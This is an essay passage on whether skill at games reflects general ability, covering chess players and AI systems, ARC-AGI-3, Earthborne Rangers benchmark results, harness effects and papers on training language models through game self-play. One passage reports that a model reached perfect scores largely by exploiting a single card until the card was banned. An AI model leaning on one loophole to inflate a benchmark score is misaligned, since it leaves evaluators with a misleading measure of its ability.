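The beauty contest illustrates the same point with a larger group. Everyone chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects the others to choose at random, and so to average 50, should choose 33. Someone who expects everybody else to work that out should choose 22, and so on down to 0. Suppose five people choose 60, 45, 33, 22 and 0. The average is 32 and two-thirds of that is about 21, so the person who chose 22 wins, while the person who followed the reasoning all the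 way to 0 finishes third.

Chess gives people little practice at judging how far others will reason. Assuming that the opponent will find the best reply is safe in chess, because an opponent's mistake can only help you. A player who makes the same assumption can lose money in the centipede game and miss the prize in the beauty contest. The specialists who rated Game Arena's games seem to have had a similar view, since they gave chess a very low mark for social reasoning.

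This also makes it hard to interpret how chess players behave in such games. A master who takes the $4 may be good at backward induction or may just expect the other player to be, while one who passes may have failed to think ahead or may have judged Ben correctly. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by having the same masters play against both other masters and students, and seeing whether they adjust. Broad strategic ability is a matter of how much they earn across different opponents, so one choice against one opponent is very weak evidence of it.

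### From the chessboard to working life

Game skill could be linked to success at work because both are related to general ability. Sala and colleagues, in their paper on academic selection, cite a 1984 meta-analysis by Hunter and Hunter that found a correlation of 0.53 between intelligence and job performance, with a stronger link in more complex jobs. If ability is the only thing that connects chess to work, the correlation between chess skill and job performance is the correlation between chess skill and intelligence, 0.22, multiplied by 0.53, or about 0.12. Chess skill would then account for a little over 1% of the variation in job performance, and the better player of a random pair would be the better worker about 54% of the time.

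This calculation is rough, and the assumption behind it could be wrong in either direction. Chess skill also reflects persistence, which may help at work in ways intelligence tests don't measure. But someone who spends thirty hours a week studying openings has less time for a career. The 0.22 also comes from chess players and the 0.53 from workers, and differences between the two groups may affect the estimate.

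If reasoning ability is the only link between chess skill and job performance, an employer who already has a candidate's score on a reliable reasoning test learns nothing more from their chess rating. The rating would be useful only as a poor substitute for the test. For a job that is mostly negotiating, a test of how candidates handle other people, such as a practice negotiation, would probably be more informative.

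### What selection leaves undecided

Selection explains the evidence on chess players well, but years of serious play may also improve the mind, which the short school trials could not test. If chess added a little to people's planning ability each year, a comparison of masters with students would look the same as it does now. Campitelli and colleagues accept that their study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they suggest that future research on transfer should target planning and reflection.

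Adjusting for intelligence would not necessarily show whether chess improves planning. If more intelligent people both plan better and play more chess, it makes sense to compare players and non-players of equal intelligence. But if chess improves planning and better planning raises intelligence scores, that comparison would remove part of the effect researchers are looking for. Whether to adjust therefore depends on the causal relationships they are trying to establish.

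It would help to test children before they take up chess and again many years later, including those who quit. Sala and Gobet also point to research on musicians that used twins to look for transfer. Identical twins have the same genes and usually the same upbringing, so comparing them removes much of the possible effect of selection. If twenty years of chess improved planning, someone who had played that long should plan better than their twin who had not.

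## Where an AI system's game skill comes from

A chess program's rating of 2000 is evidence only of its skill at chess, whereas the same rating in a person is at least weak evidence of their other abilities, because people use the same brain for chess as for everything else.

Language models fall somewhere in between. They can do many things besides play games, but a good result at one game does not show how they achieved it. The developer may have trained the model heavily on that game, or the model may have learned from thousands of recorded games on the internet. It may also work out its moves with the same general reasoning it uses on other problems. Its harness, the software that feeds it the position, keeps its notes and passes on its moves, may contribute too. Most models probably draw on several of these sources. General reasoning is the one most likely to help in an unfamiliar situation,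 so what a game score predicts depends on the mixture.

### Programs that practise one game

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi by self-play, repeatedly playing against copies of itself and improving from the results. *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange*, an opinion article in Scientific American, points out that self-play requires the rules of a game before training starts, and that AlphaZero would be "completely flummoxed" by a game it had not learned. Its developers could train it on a fourth game, but it would start as a beginner however good its chess was.

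Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, trained a small self-play program for each of 126 two-player games. Each program starts by moving at random and plays both sides. It gets 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and training makes the choices that led to wins more likely. To keep trying new things, the program makes some of its moves at random, nearly all of them at first and one in ten by the end. After the first 250,000 moves, it also plays against saved copies of its earlier self. Training stops at a million moves. In a real match, the program plays out 100 continuations from the current position and picks the move that most often leads to a win.

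In one of these games, Prime Claim, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 25, and some numbers also give points to the opponent. A program that has mastered Prime Claim can't play any of the other 125 games, because its inputs and outputs fit only that one. Yet when GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, played against such programs across the 126 games, it won only 9% of the time. A ranking based on those games would put the single-game programs far above GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o can also translate contracts and explain jokes.

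In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) similarly attribute the superhuman results of famous programs for Atari games, Go and *StarCraft* mostly to millions or billions of steps of practice in a fixed environment, rather than to humanlike adaptation.

Self-play can also leave gaps in a program's skill that don't show up in ordinary results. The program practises the positions that arise in games against copies of itself, so an opponent with a very odd style might lead it into positions that rarely came up in its training. People have such gaps too, like the chess specialists who did worse outside their own openings, but they can still fall back on calculation.

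### Recorded games in the training text

Language models learn from text that includes many chess games recorded move by move. A model that has learned to continue these records can play a sound opening without working anything out, much as a singer can perform a song in a language they don't speak.

Memory of this kind runs out quickly. In chess, each side has 20 possible first moves, so a game can start in 400 ways. There are 197,281 possible sequences after two moves each, and about 119 million after three. Most of these include bad moves, and real games follow only a small fraction of them, so memory helps for longer than these figures suggest. Still, nearly every game soon reaches a position that nobody has recorded. A model that plays well from there must have learned something more general, perhaps patterns like a chess master's chunks, or a way of calculating.

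It is hard to tell from outside which of these a model is using, though training sometimes leaves traces. The ARC Prize Foundation tests AI systems on puzzles made of coloured grids, which it sends to the models as numbers. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) quotes reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Those are the correct colours, but the prompt had not given them or named the test, so the puzzles were almost certainly in the model's training data.

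This shows familiarity with the format, not memory of the answers, because the foundation keeps its official test puzzles private. But a developer could prepare a model for the test without the answers. It could have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful attempts, repeating this until it had millions of examples. The foundation thinks something like this happened with its first two sets of puzzles, "either incidentally or intentionally". Solving a private puzzle would then be near transfer, because the model would have practised on very similar ones.

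Developers can do the same with games, which are just as easy to check. Chess is also probably the best documented of Game Arena's ten games, so recorded games are more likely to have affected the chess ranking than any of the others.

### Chollet's argument and its difficulties

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet proposed judging general intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not by how well it performs any one task. Enough practice or built-in knowledge can produce skill at a single task without making a system any better at learning the next one.

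Suppose Ada and a program both win half their games against the same opponent at a new card game. Ada needed 20 practice games to reach that level, while the program needed two million. To reach the same level at 50 more card games, Ada might need another 1,000 practice games in all and the program another 100 million. Although they scored the same at the first game, Ada is likely to do better at the others when practice is limited.

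The argument is convincing about systems like AlphaZero, and it resembles the reason a heavily coached child's chess results reveal less than a beginner's. The ARC-AGI-3 paper goes further, claiming that models reason well only where they have enough subject knowledge, whereas human reasoning "is *not* bound by domain knowledge". Research on human experts does not support such a clean contrast. Bridge experts struggled more than novices when a basic rule of the game changed, and chess masters choose good moves largely because they recognise the position. People seem to need far less practice than most AI systems, but they also reason better in familiar subjects.

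One difficulty with Chollet's proposal is deciding when practice begins. An adult who learns a puzzle game in five minutes has spent decades handling objects, and may have played a hundred other games. Ying and colleagues, who include Chollet, describe learning with a standard rule of probability in which e is the evidence and Ω is a possible account of how the game works:

P(Ω | e) ∝ P(e | Ω) × P(Ω)

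The last term is how plausible the account was before the player saw the evidence. Suppose a door opens just after a player's character steps on a tile, and this is four times as likely if the tile controls the door as if it does not. A player who began with even odds should now be 80% sure that the tile controls the door. A player who was already 90% sure of this from earlier games should now be 97% sure. The second player needs fewer tries to reach the same confidence, although both reasoned equally well.

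So practice can produce quick learning as well as skill, as long as it was on similar tasks. Chollet's puzzles limit this effect by requiring only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist, that things fall and that some things pursue goals. That makes the comparison with people fairer, though a model's training may still have included material closer to the test.

A practical objection is that a company that wants help with negotiations cares how well a system negotiates, not how many examples it learned from. If developers can afford to train systems in every field that matters, inefficient learning is mainly an expense. This objection is good where the work resembles the training, but weaker for strategy, because rivals look for situations that the system has not prepared for.

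### Changing the rules

Slightly changing a familiar game can help separate memory from reasoning. The *Scientific American* article cites the writer Martin Gardner's description of reverse tic-tac-toe, in which the first player to get three in a row loses. A program that had only learned to complete its lines would lose quickly. Someone who thinks about the new rule can find a plan that never loses when moving first, which is to take the centre and then answer each move with the square directly opposite. The first player can't complete a line through the centre because the opponent always holds one end of it, and can't complete a side of the board because the opponent would already have completed the opposite side and lost.

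Swapping the starting squares of the knights and bishops gives a similar test in chess, because every piece still moves as before but standard openings no longer help. Suppose a model's score against a fixed opponent falls from 70% to 40% after the swap. People would get worse too, so the drop alone would not prove that the model had been reciting. But if club players fell only from 70% to 60%, the model's extra loss of 20 points would be decent evidence that it relied more than they did on recorded games. A researcher would also need to check that the opponent still played well after the swap.

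The article proposes a "Gardner test," in which an AI system learns the rules of a game only when play begins. Researchers in general game playing, a field shaped largely by Michael Genesereth of Stanford University, already hold competitions of this kind with rules written in a mathematical language, but the Gardner test would use plain English. It would also fail any system that broke a rule even once. That makes sense if the aim is a system that follows orders exactly, but it would mix rule-following with strategic ability, since a model might be good at a game's strategy and still occasionally make an illegal move.

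### Secret games and generated games

Altered rules lose their value as a test once developers know which alterations to expect. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore keeps secret which game it uses in *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026). The test consists of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. Epoch generated them by playing random games to the middle and keeping the positions that had only one best move. Models see each position as text and submit one move, and illegal moves count as wrong.

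The test resembles Epoch's chess puzzles, so if two models scored the same on the chess puzzles but one did much worse on the mystery game, preparation for chess would be a likely explanation. Secrecy prevents that kind of targeted preparation, but it does not make the game unfamiliar. The parent game is well known, so its records and strategy guides are probably in every model's training text. Epoch also withholds the prompt, the positions and the models' answers, so outsiders cannot check the puzzles for mistakes.

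Verma and colleagues instead had OpenAI's o1 write rulebooks for 1,000 new games and turn each into code. They discarded games that crashed, ran too long or were too large for their self-play programs to learn, as well as games in which no version of the program could reliably beat another. In the remaining 126 games, the stronger version of the program beat the version chosen as the models' opponent 91% of the time, so a good player could beat that opponent.

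Seven language models then played 30 matches of each game. They received the rules, the current position and a list of legal moves. The four that answered directly, including GPT-4o, won 7% to 10% of their matches. The three reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, won 31% to 36%.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the win rates are long out of date, but the gap between the two kinds of model is still informative. None of them could have practised these games, so the reasoning models' advantage probably came from a general ability to work through a problem, though their training also differed from that of the other models. A person who had just read the rulebook would be a better comparison than the stronger program's 91%, because that program had practised the game for up to a million moves, while the language models were seeing it for the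 first time.

A newly written game can still contain old ideas. Isolation, one of the 126, has 13 squares in a row. Players take turns claiming a square that is not next to any claimed square, and a player who can't move loses. The first player can always win by taking the middle square and then mirroring each of the opponent's moves, an idea that also works in reverse tic-tac-toe. A model that won this way would probably be using an idea from a puzzle book in its training data, but it would also have had to recognize that the idea applied. That is a useful kind of transfer, so memory and reasoning can't always be clearly separated.

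Many of the games are also simple. Number games rose from 20% of o1's original set to 37% of the games that remained, while combat games fell from 31% to 9%, probably because they were harder to program correctly. Doing well would have shown that a model could calculate in small, clear games. Games with bluffing or bargaining would have been better evidence of broad strategic ability, but none of the listed categories requires players to talk.

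### Learning through repeated play

Good first attempts at unfamiliar games show what abilities a system already has. To see how well it learns, researchers have to let it play again. Epoch did this with *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. It used a segment that has 21 possible objectives and takes an experienced player two to four hours.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) covers three leading models of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each played the segment 10 or 30 times, with access to the rulebook and encouragement to take notes. Only the last fifth of the attempts counted, so the models could experiment in the earlier ones. They probably started better than many beginners would, but they did not improve even over 30 attempts. All three scored far below an experienced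 human player, who got about 20 out of 21.

The models' main tactical problem was fatigue, the game's version of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out, so a careless player gets fewer rounds. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round and got 15 rounds out of each day, while random play lost 3.5 cards a round and got 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1 cards a round and got 7.7 rounds, which is about a quarter of the way from random play's round count to the expert's. The models also tried few of the 32 basic types of deck, although the choice of deck could double the maximum score.

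Epoch then gave the models a strategy guide containing all the advice that one experienced player could think of. This added 2 to 3.5 objectives, which Epoch considered modest because the guide was close to an answer key. Epoch later replaced it with a better guide that recommended a particular deck and gave step-by-step instructions, and the effect was larger. The original result is therefore weaker evidence about models' ability to use good advice than it first seemed.

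The rest of the July finding was also soon out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, as it stood in November 2026, reports that leading models have averaged above the median human since GPT-6 Astra and occasionally match the best human. The 13 people behind the human figures came from the personal and professional networks of the test's creators and could practise for up to 60 hours. The group is small, but its members were probably unusually keen, which if anything makes the models' results more impressive.

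Much of Astra's first success came from one card. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a staff page for one of the test's creators, Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting the card, which let it avoid much of the fatigue and travel that the game is about. Epoch banned the card in September. Finding this use was an achievement, because earlier models had played the card without discovering what it could do, and the best human player relied on it too. But a score that depends on one trick is a poor measure of how well a player plans and adapts, so the ban was probably right.

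AI models now show signs of learning from practice, as well as higher starting scores. Epoch compares a model's best result after eight practice attempts with its best result when it has only two attempts and both count. At the time of an outside audit in July, the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five of the game's 21 objectives from practice in one setting, the largest gain Epoch reports, and other leading models had gained two or three. These gains are useful, though most of the comparisons rest on small samples. Raising the number of attempts to 18 added little.

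The Generality Labs audit found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. It recommended forcing them to reorganise the notes regularly. Epoch refused because keeping good notes is part of what it wants to measure. That is a fair choice, but it means the score reflects the harness as well as the model. When a long history no longer fits, the software replaces it with a summary (compaction). Triggering compaction earlier raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. These effects were about as large as that of the original strategy guide.

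### ARC-AGI-3

Progress on unfamiliar games was fastest in ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. Each game appears as a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player has up to five keys and an undo button and can select a cell, but receives no instructions or stated goal. A player might discover that a key rotates a shape, guess that the shape has to match a gap in a wall, and apply this two levels later, when a moving obstacle has been added.

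The foundation took care to keep the games different from existing ones and from each other. It tested whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together, which would mean the games were probably too similar. It also ran up to a million random moves on each game to make sure that nobody could get past the easy opening level by luck.

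The score rewards learning quickly, in line with Chollet's argument. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for a level is the number of actions a person needed divided by the number the AI system needed, and then squared. A system that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Taking fewer actions than the person earns no bonus. A model that scores 8% may therefore have solved many more than 8% of the levels, but slowly.

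The table combines the launch results with later ones from ARC Prize's *Results* and from the foundation's analysis of Astra.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Every model tested at launch | Below 1% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
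| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains why the same model received two different scores. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories.

The harness also changed how much the amount of reasoning mattered. The table gives Astra's scores at each setting for reasoning effort.

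| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its earlier reasoning available, Astra did almost perfectly at every effort setting. Without it, extra effort usually helped a lot, perhaps because the model had to work out the same things repeatedly. The dip at low effort is odd, and I would not draw conclusions from it. The top score of 99.9% cost about $19,000 to produce, less than the $26,000 for the 62.7% score.

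Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that ARC Prize also revised five metrics after the launch. The headline goes too far, however, because GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, did much worse with similar help from memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described giving Sol retained reasoning and compaction. The Decoder reported that the official harness had been discarding Sol's reasoning after every action. Tripling Sol's official score would give about 23%, and tripling its 13.33% on the public games would give 40%.

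### What a harness can add

A harness that preserves a model's own reasoning is very different from one that contains other people's reasoning. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 game with a harness hand-built for the task, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Most of the skill behind the first score came from the people who built the harness, and it did not transfer to the second game.

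*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, presents a harder case. Their harness, Schema, makes a model write down each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan inside it. Using Schema, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games, when the best verified score on the private ones was 7.78%. The method is general and leaves the models' parameters unchanged. But ARC Prize has not verified the result, and the team used the stronger model to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better score. Developers can also tune a harness to public games, so the private games would be a better test.

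The Standard harness shows what a model can do alone, but the Provider Adapter is more relevant to someone who plans to use the model at work, since real products also keep a history. ARC Prize now reports both and labels them. GPT-6's 99.95% in ARC Prize's general results table matches the Provider Adapter run, so the other scores near 100% probably come from similar set-ups. The gap between those scores and the 62.7% should not be read as two months of progress.

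### How far ARC-AGI-3 shows general ability

With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. By the standard Chollet proposed, this is strong evidence of quick learning. The median is easier to beat than the second-best of ten first-time players, the baseline The Decoder described at launch, but 51.7% is still a large margin.

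Counting only actions also leaves out the computation a model uses to reason between moves. The foundation calls its choice to reduce every resource to actions "opinionated". That run cost $17,332. Even if it had included all 135 games in the benchmark, this would be about $128 a game, compared with about $13 that ARC Prize paid people for each game they attempted. A model that simulates a hundred plans before each move may use few actions and still be an inefficient learner in terms of computation. For most practical purposes, saving actions matters more, since mistakes in the world tend to cost more than computation.

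It is harder to tell whether models got better at unfamiliar games in general or only at games like these. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public demonstration games, and the foundation already suspects that developers' training covered its earlier puzzles. Some models' results suggest that skill at those puzzles was indeed narrow. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous set, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, where the puzzles respond to the model's actions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 83.9% and 72.44% on the same two sets. Differences in harness could account for some of the gap between the two models on ARC-AGI-3.

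On the other hand, several tests improved at about the same time. Models began to beat the median person at *Earthborne Rangers*, a game that few developers would train on. Epoch AI also reports that models went from barely beating *Slay the Spire*, a popular card-based video game, to winning more than 90% of the time at its easiest setting and up to 20% at its hardest. Targeted training might explain any one of these gains, but it less plausibly explains all of them. Much of the rise probably comes from a general improvement in planning and in handling long histories, with some help from training on similar puzzles.

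Astra's methods also look much more like working out a new game than recalling an old one. In its notes, it invented a shorthand for the objects, rules and plans in each game. When researchers gave it a place to run code, it wrote small programs for each game, including one that predicted where a maze's moving patrols would go next. The Decoder reports that in July Claude Opus 5 had already translated the games into algebra, which ARC Prize's researchers had not seen a model do before.

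ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, partly because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The games are also limited as a test of strategic ability. A patrol in one of these mazes follows its rules whatever the player expects, so a program can predict it perfectly after watching it for a while, but a rival in a negotiation may notice the prediction and do something else.

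## Whether training language models on games improves other abilities

Since 2025, several research groups have run experiments on language models similar to the school chess trials. They train a small model on simple games, then test it on mathematics, science and logic.

In these experiments, unlike in a school trial, researchers can copy a model and train each copy differently. The groups are identical at the start, so selection cannot explain a difference at the end. Training still involves chance, though, so a gap of a point or two between single copies is weak evidence, as it would be between two classes of children.

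### How a language model learns by playing itself

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, adapted self-play, the method behind AlphaZero, to language models. The models played tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game, all in text. Kuhn poker has a deck of three cards and allows a single bet of one chip. In the negotiation game, two players trade resources that they value differently, and the player whose holdings gain more value wins.

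The model receives a written description of the position and of its own role, then writes out some reasoning and a move. A program makes the move and sends the new position to the same model, which now plays the other side. The model gets a reward only at the end of the game: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make what it wrote as the winner more likely and what it wrote as the loser less likely. Because the opponent is the same model, it improves at the same rate, and the games stay about equally hard.

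Kuhn poker shows the kind of reasoning that training on games can encourage. Each player stakes one chip before the cards are dealt. A player with the lowest card who faces a bet loses one chip by folding and two by calling, so folding is right. With the middle card, the right choice depends on the chance p that the opponent is bluffing with the lowest card. Calling is worth 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 chips on average and folding loses one, so calling is right if p is more than a quarter. Luck decides many single games, but a model that works this out will win more often over thousands of games.

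Some roles are also easier than others. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so a win by the second player says more about how well it played. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average, b, of the results for each role in each game, and the model learns from the difference, A, between the actual result R and that average:

b ← 0.95b + 0.05R

A = R − b

If the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win counts for about 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. A single average for both roles would be useless because it is always zero, since one player's win is the other's loss.

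When training did not use the separate averages, the model wrote less and less reasoning until it gave only moves, and its score on mathematics tests fell from 35% to 12%. So training on games can also damage a model's other abilities.

### What SPIRAL found

Liu and colleagues tested five models on eight benchmarks. Six were sets of mathematics problems, one had graduate-level science questions and one covered many academic subjects. The table gives the average scores in per cent. The models in the imitation column trained on 25,000 winning games by Qwen3-32B, a larger model, instead of playing themselves.

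| Model | Before training | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

A gain of 10.5 points from three simple games is striking, because the games involve no school mathematics beyond a little arithmetic. Kuhn poker alone produced nine-tenths of the gain, raising Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4. The improvement probably came from practice at something the tests also require, such as working through a problem in steps and finishing with a clear answer, since a three-card game is unlikely to teach that much mathematics.

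The differences between the models support the same conclusion. The first three gained between 8 and 10.5 points. They are base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little or no training in answering questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained 2.0 points, and the DeepSeek model, which had already been trained in reasoning, gained 1.4.

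The base model also played the games very badly. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, it won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games, while a player that moved at random won 24.5%. It won 0.2% of its games of Pig Dice, which none of the models had practised, but every game-trained version won at least 97%, including one that had practised only tic-tac-toe. Practising tic-tac-toe does not teach a model to play Pig Dice, so the base model was probably failing to produce sensible moves at all. Across six games, the version trained on all three games won 59.5% on average, compared with 57.6% for an ordinary instruction-tuned model without any of this game training.

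To find out what had carried over, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, their model reasoned case by case in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, and calculated expected values in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions. Case-by-case analysis is useful in both games and mathematics, so it is a plausible route for transfer. The 28% seems high for competition mathematics, where few problems call for expected values, so GPT-4.1 may have applied that label too often.

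### The missing comparison

SPIRAL compares its trained models mainly with the untrained model, which is equivalent to a passive control group in research on people. The imitation group is a more informative comparison, but it also practised games. So the experiment shows that self-play on games helped these models, and that it helped base models more than copying games did, but it can't show that games are better than other exercises that make a base model reason at length.

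Reinforcement learning may help even when the reward has little to do with the quality of the answer, because it can strengthen useful habits that a base model already has. Liu and colleagues consider this possibility, citing 2025 work on such "spurious rewards" by Rulin Shao and others, and respond with an experiment. They trained one copy of their model against an opponent that moved at random, so the model could often win without playing well, and its performance collapsed. Another copy, trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but its gains elsewhere were smaller than those from self-play.

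This is decent evidence that the opponent has to improve along with the model. But it compares one way of practising games with another, so it doesn't address the other worry, that a copy rewarded for solving puzzles of rising difficulty might have improved just as much.

### Rewarding general reasoning

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to make more of the skill transfer. Under SPIRAL, a model that wins by a rule of thumb such as "a king beats a queen" gets the same reward as one that compares its options by expected value, though only the second habit is of use outside cards. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 read a sample of the games and rate the model's reasoning. One rating, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is. The other, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether it deepens and adapts during the game. The model then learns from:

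A × φ + 0.2 × ψ

A win with A = 0.6 counts for 0.6 + 0.2, or 0.8, if the reasoning was abstract and kept developing. If the model won by rote, the win counts for −0.2, so training discourages the play that won. Oddly, the formula penalizes a loss more when the reasoning was abstract. A loss with A = −1.4 counts for −1.2 if the reasoning was abstract and only −0.2 if it was rote.

After training on the same three games, Qwen3-4B-Base improved on mathematics, science and knowledge tests, and gained 10 points on a programming test. Its score rose from 10% to 20% on a 2024 mathematics competition and from 3.3% to 13.3% on the 2025 one. Each competition has 30 problems, so each gain is three more correct answers.

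Feng and colleagues also trained a copy with SPIRAL's own code. On another set of competition problems it scored 45%, below the untrained model's 50%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% on problems from the same competition. The set has only about 40 problems, so the drop is two answers and could be chance. Feng and colleagues' training may also have been too short, at about 30 hours on a single graphics chip per run, against about 200 for SPIRAL. Even so, the SPIRAL gain looks less dependable than the original paper suggests.

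STRATAGEM compares two ways of training on the same games, so these results don't show whether games are better training material than other tasks. It is like a trial that compares two chess courses but has no group taught something else, such as drama.

### Games with a partner

Most real strategy involves cooperation as well as competition, so *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which partners see each other's cards but not their own and have to give hints. Qwen3-4B's developer had already trained it to reason.

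They then tested the model on mathematics and knowledge questions in three settings: alone, in a debate where models argue for different answers before a judge, and in AutoGen, a system where models cooperate. The table gives average scores over seven tests.

| Training | Alone | Debate | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| SPIRAL | 63.8 | 73.4 | 80.1 |
| Tic-tac-toe only | 63.5 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
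| Kuhn poker only | 61.4 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| Hanabi only | 62.1 | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| All three games | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

The model trained on all three games gained about 2 points when working alone, 3.5 in debate and 3 in cooperation. The extra point or so in debate and cooperation may reflect better handling of other agents, since an improvement in general reasoning alone might be expected to produce similar gains in all three settings. Yuan and colleagues support this with transcripts. In a debate, the trained model identified its role as arguing the negative side, much as it had identified itself as the second player in tic-tac-toe. It also made fewer mistakes such as ignoring what the other model had written.

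The evidence for separate competitive and cooperative skills is weaker than claimed. The Hanabi specialist did well in the cooperative system, but the poker specialist did exactly as well. Some of the headline gains are also small. The cooperative system's 10-point gain on competition mathematics was a rise from 17 to 20 correct answers out of 30, and when the model worked alone, its score on the same test fell by one answer.

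One side experiment, which bears on what a game score means, trained some copies of the model against a fixed expert instead of by self-play. The table compares two copies that practised only tic-tac-toe. Each cell gives the scores when moving first and when moving second, and higher is better.

| Opponent in training | Tic-tac-toe | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | 75.3 / 32.1 | 30.7 / 14.9 |
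| Fixed expert | 88.0 / 42.0 | 20.4 / 5.7 |

The copy that practised against the expert became better at tic-tac-toe and worse at Connect Four, a similar game with a larger board. A copy that practised poker against a fixed expert scored zero on every game except poker. A test on tic-tac-toe alone would have made the tic-tac-toe copy look like the better strategist, even though its skill was narrower.

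Yuan and colleagues compare their model with an untrained copy and with copies trained on other games. Like the previous two experiments, theirs has no comparison model trained on something other than games.

### GameSmith and its comparison groups

*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included that group and used far more games. GPT-5 wrote new ones by filling in gaps in three fixed templates, for placing pieces on a grid, betting on cards and trading resources. In one card game, for example, the winning hand is the one whose ranks add up closest to a target without going over it. A different model then wrote its own version of each game from the rules, and Li and colleagues rejected any game where the two versions gave different results. They ended up with 26 new games, plus the three from SPIRAL, in 336 variants.

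Training began with distillation, in which Qwen3-32B played the games against itself and the smaller model learned to imitate its reasoning and moves. The smaller model then improved further by self-play.

The important comparison is in the first stage, where some copies imitated the same teacher solving logic questions, spatial puzzles and competition mathematics instead of playing games. This group resembles an active control group because its training had the same teacher, answer format and total length of text. The table gives average scores on 13 tests.

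| Model | Before training | Non-game reasoning | Three SPIRAL games | Synthesised games | After further self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Qwen3-4B-Base gained 17.0 points from imitating the synthesised games and 15.3 points from the same amount of non-game reasoning, so about 90% of the gain was available without games. Non-game reasoning gave about 80% of the gain from games for Qwen3-8B-Base and 70% for GLM-4-9B, but more than twice the gain from games for Mistral-Nemo. Averaged over the four models, games gave only 0.6 points more than non-game reasoning.

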